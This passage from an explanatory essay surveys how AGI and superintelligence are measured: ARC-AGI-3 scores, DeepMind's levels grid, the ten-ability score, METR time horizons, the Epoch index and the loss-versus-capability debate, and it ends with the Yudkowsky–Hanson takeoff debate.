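|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. OpenAI described the effect on an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model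 scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" and memory preserved, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard setup.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with its own notes, and it wants the same conditions for every company. But people taking a test keep their thoughts between moves and don't have to rely on notes alone. Preserving a model's reasoning also differs from writing a harness (the software around a model) for a particular game. With a game-specific harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness fitted and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The higher column is therefore a reasonable measure of what the complete system can do, and the lower one is a fairer way to compare companies.

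The main weakness of ARC-AGI-3 is that it counts the actions a system takes in the game but not its practice beforehand. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. The Decoder reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. When one of those games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor. Chollet's 2019 objection that developers can raise a system's skill at a task through extensive training therefore applies to his own test.

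The score does not measure cost, which is another kind of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $139 a game even if it had covered all 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### DeepMind's grid of performance and breadth

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 that people stop looking for one threshold. They classified systems by performance and, separately, by whether they are narrow or general. The performance levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill.

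| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | About equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the top 10% | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the top 1% | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

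The grid shows how a chess program can be superhuman without being close to superintelligence. It also shows why "human-level" is too vague, since it doesn't specify which humans are the comparison. The median adult cannot translate Finnish, so a machine that can translate a few phrases is better than the median adult but far worse than the median translator.

Genewein and colleagues, also at DeepMind, equate AGI with the "Competent" level of the general column, but loosely describe that level as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. This is an easier standard than the grid's for tasks that few people have the skill to do. They still judged in 2026 that models were "not yet general enough", despite being superhuman in many respects. They gave no score, and the grid provides no way to calculate one, because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong in the general column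 and how many a system has to master.

### A score from ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which groups mental abilities using more than a century of test results.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100 points across ten broad abilities worth 10 points each. The tests include saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, keeping to a musical beat, and applying a user's earlier correction without a reminder. The definition leaves out physical skills and is not meant to predict how much work a system could automate.

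| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 out of 100 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3) overstates how close it was to general intelligence, because the zero means that it could not learn anything new and retain it. A person who forgot each day's work overnight would struggle in most jobs, even with perfect marks in mathematics.

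Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that adding up the points lets a strength cancel out a weakness. He replaced the ordinary average with a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, then

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores. As p approaches minus infinity, only the weakest ability counts. The table applies three of these rules to GPT-5 and to an imaginary model that differs only in scoring 3 out of 10 for memory storage.

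| Rule | GPT-5 | With memory storage at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 15% | 54% |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 30% |

The three extra points barely change the ordinary average but more than triple the geometric mean. If each model is scored by its weakest ability, GPT-5 made no progress over GPT-4, because both scored zero for memory storage.

Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for every p between −1 and 1. Using a slightly earlier set of scores that totalled 58%, he got 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. These figures depend on how he handles scores of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The geometric mean in the table uses one millionth of full marks. Using one thousandth would have raised it from 15% to 31%, and there is no psychological basis for choosing between the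 two.

Under every averaging rule, a system counts as AGI only if it scores 100% on every ability, because any lower score would pull the average below 100%. The choice of rule affects how far away AGI appears to be. It would also affect which systems qualify if someone lowered the threshold to 90%, since a system that retained nothing could then qualify under the ordinary average.

The theory behind the ten abilities is also not enough to determine the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that someone must still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight each ability and what memory aids to allow. Equal weights make reaction speed as important as reasoning. The ARC results suggest that the rules on memory aids could greatly affect the score for the ability on which GPT-5 got zero.

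Hendrycks and colleagues have published results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old. Later models are far better at mathematics, but GPT-5 already had full marks in that subject, so their most famous achievements would add nothing to the total score.

### A comparison with a sample of people, and a search for failures

In March 2026, Google DeepMind announced another proposed list of ten abilities in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026). The list includes reasoning, memory, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Researchers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of people, then find where each system falls in the range of human results.

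This produces a profile instead of a pass mark, and it does not require deciding what a well-educated adult can do. But the framework came without scores for any model because most of the tests did not exist, so DeepMind opened a competition with $200,000 in prizes to create them. A ranking among people also cannot show whether a system that beats everyone in the sample is slightly or vastly better than the best person.

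Developers can train a system for any fixed list of tasks, so Shane Legg proposes having people look for failures. In an interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said he would accept a system as AGI if it matched people on a wide range of cognitive tests and nobody who tried could come up with a new task on which it did worse than people. He has since made the second part stricter. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, teams would spend months searching for failures with access to every detail of the system.

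This is probably the hardest of the tests to cheat, but passing it would show only that those teams had found nothing. They would also have to agree on what a typical person can do, because failing a task that most people also fail would not count against the machine.

### Has AGI arrived?

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived," referring to GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts the exchange and agrees with Huang's conclusion, though it calls his post closer to marketing than to measurement.

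Forrester, a firm of business analysts, had defined AGI a year earlier as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected AGI to develop in four stages. The first, "competent AGI", works within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester considered Astra to have reached this stage because it wrote its own software tools while playing the ARC games and improved as it played.

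DeepMind's researchers use almost the same phrase for a much more demanding standard. Their "Competent AGI" has to perform at least as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they do not think any model does. Because the two standards differ, both verdicts could be correct.

| Who | What they mean by AGI | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Gave no definition | It has arrived |
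| Forrester | A first stage that works in one domain under supervision | It has arrived, but only just |
| ARC Prize | Can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | Astra is progress, but they do not claim it is AGI |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive tasks most people can do | Too early to declare |
| Hassabis | Everything the human mind can do, including the work of geniuses | Two to three years away |
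| Marcus | The same as Hassabis | Not this decade |

OpenAI had made much of ARC Prize's test, but Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some models may already be a kind of AGI, since Claude writes code about as well as the company's best engineers, but coding is only one skill.

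Most of the disagreement would disappear if everyone used the same definition. Hassabis could accept that Astra meets Forrester's first stage, and Forrester says that Astra is not superintelligent. Marcus has added to the confusion by endorsing two definitions with different standards. The one he co-wrote with Hendrycks and colleagues requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, while Hassabis's requires achievements beyond most such adults, such as founding a new branch of physics.

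Some of the disagreement would remain. Marcus and Hassabis share a definition but disagree about when AGI will arrive, so their dispute is about how fast the technology will improve. People who agree that AGI has to learn can still disagree about whether learning that lasts for one session is enough.

### The forecasts of Legg and Hassabis

DeepMind co-founders Legg and Hassabis make forecasts that refer to different things. Legg's scale runs from minimal AGI to full AGI and then to superintelligence. Full AGI covers the entire range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that he was still comfortable with the 50% estimate, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun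 safety controls, FT reports*.

Hassabis has changed his forecast more. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and in October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* links the change partly to progress in AI agents. It also reports that he admitted using urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, so the exact dates should be treated with some caution.

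Demis Hassabis gave a very strict definition of AGI at Davos in January. Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as requiring a system to exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can." It would have to come up with important conjectures itself, not just solve famous ones, as well as produce a theory like general relativity and create a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence, such as an athlete's control of the body.

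If Hassabis still means all that by AGI, his forecast is much bolder than Legg's. In December 2025, Legg put minimal AGI about two years away, which on his timetable implies full AGI between about 2030 and 2034. Hassabis now expects something at least as demanding as full AGI by 2029.

### Where the strongest models still fall short

The weakness with the most support is that models do not retain what they learn. Forrester, although it thinks AGI has arrived, notes that what Astra learned in the ARC games was lost at the end of each run. A model's weights do not change during use, so developers or users have to store new lessons somewhere else. In April, Hassabis listed lasting learning among the problems researchers still had to solve, along with memory over long tasks. The ARC scores support his point about memory. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra still scored about 30 percentage points lower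 when it had to rely on its own notes, and even Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in the standard setup, was 19 points below a full score.

There is less evidence about how well models work with people. Forrester judges that models can clarify a goal by asking questions, though unreliably, but that they do not negotiate trade-offs or adapt to someone's preferences over months as a colleague would. This is partly because they do not retain what they learn.

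The evidence for two other weaknesses comes mainly from the opinions of heavy users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, wrote in late November that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in the ten-ability score, but those tests check for clear and organised prose, which can still be far from worth reading. A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports user complaints about Astra, the first model to get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Neither Mowshowitz nor TecStudio gives a failure rate that can be compared with a person's.

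Weak physical skills count against a claim of AGI only if the definition includes them. In January, Hassabis said robotics was still far from what elite athletes can do, but a system without a body could meet the definitions that Legg and Hendrycks use.

Invention is the hardest to judge because models improved so much during 2026. When Hassabis said in January that they were nowhere near the creativity of the greatest scientists, nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. But the hypothesis was an existing conjecture, and his test was whether a system could think of the conjecture. ARC Prize sees the same gap and is designing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, around tasks that cannot be solved by applying existing ideas.

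## What "a thousand times more intelligent" could mean (claims and measures, 2023 to 2026)

A test of AGI can show at best that a system has matched people. Some of the executives who fund AI research already predict how many times more intelligent than people AI will become. Alexandr Wang's figure is a thousand. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, has given several others.

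In 2024 Son predicted AI 10,000 times smarter than people within about ten years. In 2026 he told CNBC that superintelligence would arrive within two years and that AI might become ten times better than an average person in many fields, according to Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială*. That October, the host of a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone reminded him of his 10,000 figure. Son replied by talking about AI a thousand times smarter and dismissed the question of how to define it, according to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the conversation.

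| Speaker | Date | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son | 2024 | 10,000 | Humans |
| Son | 2026, to CNBC | 10, in many fields | An average person |
| Son | October 2026 | 1,000 | Humans |
| Wang | 22 November 2026 | 1,000, in every field | Humans |

Neither Son nor Wang gave a unit, so nobody can tell whether Son has become more or less ambitious since 2024. Wang also changed the comparison within a single post. TheWrap quotes him writing that models will surpass "humanity" and outperform "the best humans", and that a superintelligence would be a thousand times smarter than "humans". Surpassing humanity as a whole is much harder than surpassing any individual.

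### Why "times" needs a true zero

The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the usual classification of scales in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero is a convention, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale has equal steps and a zero that means "none", as with length or time.

"Times" makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. On that scale, a day at 20 °C is about 1.04 times as hot as one at 10 °C. The ratio of the Celsius readings is 2, and the ratio of the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50, is 1.36, because neither scale starts at absolute zero.

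IQ can't show that a system is a thousand times more intelligent than a person, because it ranks people against each other. Test makers try their questions on a large sample of people and convert the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. Someone who scores 130 did better than about 98% of people, but is not 30% more intelligent than average. Multiples of an IQ score have no meaning because the average of 100 is an arbitrary choice. If test makers had set it at 0, a thousand times the average would also be 0.

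The number of people also limits how high an IQ ranking can go. On the usual bell curve, the highest IQ among eight billion people would be about 195. A thousand times the average would be an IQ of 100,000, or 6,660 standard deviations above the mean, and no comparison with people could establish such a score.

Son's and Wang's numbers have a meaning only when applied to a quantity with a true zero, such as hours, workers or mistakes, and the result depends heavily on which one.

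### A thousand times faster

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence can do everything a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks vastly better. A multiple such as "a thousand times" is easy to apply to speed or to the number of intellects, but harder to apply to quality, which has no obvious unit.

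A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person's could do a century of thinking in about 37 days, and the work of a four-year doctorate in a day and a half. Machines have already passed this multiple in some narrow respects. Genewein and colleagues note that a language model can take in several books in seconds. A person who spends six hours on each book reads thousands of times more slowly. But greater speed does not necessarily bring better understanding, as Vinge argued with his example of a dog's mind.

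To a mind like this, everything else would seem to slow down by the same factor. Waiting a week for a cell culture to grow would feel like waiting 19 years. Hutter imagined digital minds living in a simulated world that keeps speeding up. They might not notice the acceleration and instead see the physical world outside slow down tremendously.

Waiting limits the benefit of thinking faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which the researcher spends 60 thinking and 40 waiting for experiments to finish. Thinking a thousand times faster reduces the 60 days to about an hour and a half, but the project still takes just over 40 days, so it is only about two and a half times faster overall.

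### A thousand copies

Copies run into a similar limit. Computer scientists calculate it with Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl, a designer of mainframe computers, proposed in 1967. If a share s of a task has to happen in sequence and N workers can divide the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

A report might take one worker 100 hours, including 10 hours of steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand copies of that worker could finish the other 90 hours of work in under six minutes, but the report would still take a little over 10 hours. The speed-up is about 9.9 times, and a million copies would raise it only to about 10.

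| Share that must happen in sequence | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The top row describes work such as answering a thousand separate customers. A thousand copies do a thousand times as much of this work as one copy, but no customer gets a better answer.

Amdahl's law does not account for coordination, which takes up a lot of time in human organisations. Genewein and colleagues give reasons why AI collectives might lose less time to it. An owner can copy a system's memory along with its program, so a new copy starts with all the experience of the original. Identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training would make to their weights. But they also share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them are less useful than a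 thousand different experts.

Many attempts can partly substitute for quality when answers are easy to check. If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a certain proof in one attempt, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the model has no chance of finding the proof in one attempt, a thousand attempts won't find it either.

### DeepMind's bar: beating an army of experts

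Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as a system that exceeds large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a minimum, they imagine a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

They chose 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so a standard based on people with the latest technology would keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could spend the ten years building a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

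To meet this bar, the system would have to do better in one year than 10,000 people working for ten years, who put in 100,000 working years between them. Its rate of work would therefore be at least 100,000 times that of a single expert, well above both Wang's figure and Son's. But the system could consist of millions of instances, so no single instance would have to be 100,000 times smarter than an expert. The system might count as 100,000 times more productive than an expert while being only slightly better at any one step of the work.

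Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, which a system would meet if adding a large group of people no longer improved its results. They decided against it, partly because people might keep improving the results of very advanced systems for a long time. They also thought it would wrongly suggest that such a system needs no guidance from people, when someone would still have to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

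### Tasks a thousand times as long

Measuring quality is harder, and researchers have tried several substitutes. One is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. METR times them on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives early results of two seconds for GPT-2, about five minutes for GPT-4 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, according to Understanding AI.

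Time has a true zero, so multiplying a time horizon makes sense. A thousand times one hour is 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, and a thousand times 12 hours is six working years.

Time horizon has already risen more than a thousandfold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1,500 times that of GPT-2, which came out six years earlier, and Claude Opus 4.6's was over 20,000 times GPT-2's. If time horizon were intelligence, AI would already have reached Son's multiple of 10,000 relative to GPT-2. Few people would describe the improvement as a multiple of intelligence, since GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph and has no meaningful score on most tasks its successors do.

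It is also unclear what human figure one would multiply by a thousand. The scale measures tasks by how long people take to do them, so a skilled person given a year can usually do a year-long task. An AI with a one-year horizon would match that person on such tasks, but its horizon would be the same whether it finished in an afternoon or needed ten attempts.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they have clear instructions and a computer can score them. METR rated their messiness at 3.2 out of 16 on average, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the longer tasks require more specialist knowledge, so a longer horizon may partly reflect that knowledge.

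The estimates become less precise as models improve, because testers have few tasks long enough to make the models fail. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

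### Scores with a ceiling

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a true zero, the score of an agent that never earns any reward. But its maximum is 1, so a system could score a thousand times higher than people only if people score 0.001 or less, and nobody knows the human score.

Measuring failures avoids the ceiling on scores. If a person scored 0.9 and a machine 0.9999, the machine's score would be only 11% higher, but its shortfall from a perfect 1 would be a thousandth of the person's. Similarly, if a pharmacist misread one prescription in a hundred and a machine misread one in 100,000, the machine would be about 1% more accurate and make a thousand times fewer mistakes. A company selling the machine would probably advertise the thousandfold reduction in mistakes, although both descriptions are correct.

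### One number from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that this approach puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, even if nobody has run every model on every benchmark.

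In the standard form of the theory, a model of capability C taking a benchmark of difficulty D can expect to score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.2. A model at 140 will get about 12% of the questions right, a model at 150 will get 50%, and a model at 160 will get 88%.

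The formula uses only the difference between capability C and difficulty D. Adding 100 to every C and D would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary. Doubling every C and D while halving every a would also leave them unchanged, so the size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was about 0.6 units in an earlier version of the scale and is about 12 points in the present one.

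The index is therefore an interval scale, so ratios between its scores are not meaningful. GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162, but that does not mean Fable 5 is about 1.3 times as capable. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 20, GPT-4 would score about −4 and Fable 5 about 32. The index also lists only AI models, so it has no human score to multiply by a thousand.

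Differences in score are meaningful because a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor, although that factor varies from benchmark to benchmark. Rates of change can also be compared, even though "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on this scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year among ordinary language models and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. One can reasonably say that progress became more than twice as fast.

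The index also gives some idea of what a thousandfold increase in effective compute does. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold every three years. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 came out a little over three years apart and differ by 36 points on the index. On these figures, a thousandfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a gain of roughly 36 points.

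That was a large step, but it may not be a guide to the next one. Genewein and colleagues think capabilities could grow in proportion to effective compute, by only a constant amount for each tenfold increase, or at some rate in between. Raw compute is an even poorer guide. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that many needed far fewer.

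### Perplexity

Benchmarks become less useful as models master them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November 2026 that measuring how well a model predicts text after pretraining would be simpler and stay useful for longer.

Developers calculate it as follows. A model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose that the three tokens that actually come next had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms:

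(0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) / 3 = 0.77.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here gives 2.15. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token perfectly would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki's article for OpenAI gives several models' loss on the company's internal code. The table adds their perplexities, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

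| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Perplexity fell by only 14% between GPT-4 and the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs. Pachocki recalls colleagues watching a single Slack thread where answers arrived one after another to questions they had long thought about. He says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

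A small difference in loss per token accumulates over a long text. If one model's loss is 0.15 lower than another's, it assigns each correct token a probability about 1.16 times as high, on average. Over 46 tokens, a couple of lines of text, the probability it assigns to the true continuation becomes about a thousand times as high as the weaker model's. Over 1,000 tokens the factor is about 10⁶⁵. These ratios are real, but they compare probabilities of a text, and treating them as multiples of intelligence would be absurd.

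Pachocki also acknowledges that some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, and 94% of it if the floor were 0.75. Pachocki expects very small improvements in loss near the floor to bring large gains in intelligence.

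### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Pachocki had conceded much of this, noting that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without reducing its perplexity.

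Kaplan showed the size of the effect by comparing the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The figures in the table come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, except the perplexities, which are calculated from the losses.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
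| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The differences are smaller among Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which also predict text almost equally well and score 130, 133 and 140.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic adds its own benchmarks. But the public index shows the same pattern. GPT-4o scores 129 and o3 scores 147, an 18-point gain that would have taken three years at the old rate of 6 points a year.

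Pachocki's and Kaplan's figures are compatible. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out, and a model can have abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. Kaplan's comparison shows that later training can matter more than a modest improvement in loss, but not that loss is unimportant. 凤凰网 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2.

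No one can yet use loss to rank companies either. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Pachocki had proposed loss as one basis for common limits on AI development, but Kaplan warned that companies could easily manipulate it. For example, a developer could make a model look weaker by removing the kind of text used in the measurement from its training data.

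### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues list several kinds of limit that would apply to any system, however intelligent. The most basic are physical. Bremermann's limit caps the computing speed of a kilogram of matter at about 10⁵⁰ bits a second, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of given size and energy can hold. Present computers are far below both limits.

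The speed of light would become a limit sooner. A signal takes about 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a person's, the round trip would feel like more than two minutes. If such a mind were spread across the planet, its parts would have to work fairly independently.

Computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require, gives limits that depend on the problem. When the work grows quickly with the size of the problem, even a thousand times the computing power helps only modestly.

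| How the work grows | Effect of a thousand times the computing power |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | Problems 1,000 times larger |
| With the cube of size | Problems 10 times larger |
| Doubles with each added item | Problems with 10 more items |

Chess is close to the bottom row. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so a program that examined every line of play could look only about two moves further ahead, one for each player, with a thousand times more computing power. Yet chess programs far surpass people, because they search selectively and judge positions well. Complexity theory usually describes the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues point out that an approximate answer is often good enough and takes far less work.

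A lack of information can be harder to overcome than a lack of computing power. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If the error doubles every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the measurements but could not recover information missing from them.

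These limits mean that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it could cure ageing or restore the climate, since a feat can be well within the laws of physics and still be too slow or expensive to carry out.

Greater intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed to answer a question, but only up to a limit. Suppose that one of a million chemicals has a certain effect, and that each test takes a month and gives a yes or a no. Testing the chemicals one at a time would take about 500,000 tests on average. A better experimenter would test mixtures, ruling out half the remaining candidates each time, and would need only 20 tests. Nobody could guarantee success with fewer, because 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities. With careful planning, all 20 tests could run at the same time, but the answer would still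 take a month unless a computer could simulate the chemistry accurately enough to replace the tests.

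## How AI might pass from human level to far beyond it (models since 2008 and the evidence of 2026)

The physical limits on intelligence are far above the human level, so they do not determine how quickly AI could move from that level to the limits. Forecasts have ranged from hours to centuries. Most of the disagreement is about feedback. Better AI speeds up AI research, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. For years people could argue about this only from analogies and the history of other technologies, but in 2026 outside researchers measured some of the feedback inside one company.

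### A leap in one place or growth everywhere

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated how AI might pass far beyond human level on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They agreed that machines could surpass people and greatly speed up history, but disagreed about whether this would happen in one place.

Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to get far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. People had improved their tools for thousands of years with much the same brains, he argued, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would be improving its ability to make further improvements. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite without much effect until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other to split, and from then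 on the reaction grew by itself. Yudkowsky thought it would take an unlikely coincidence for self-improvement to settle at a pace people could comfortably follow.

Hanson estimated from economic history that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, every 1,000 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another change of that size would make it double every few weeks or months. But even the industrial revolution spread across many countries, because useful innovations are mostly small, come from many people and spread through copying and trade. Hanson expected a capable AI to need an enormous amount of knowledge, more than one small team could produce.

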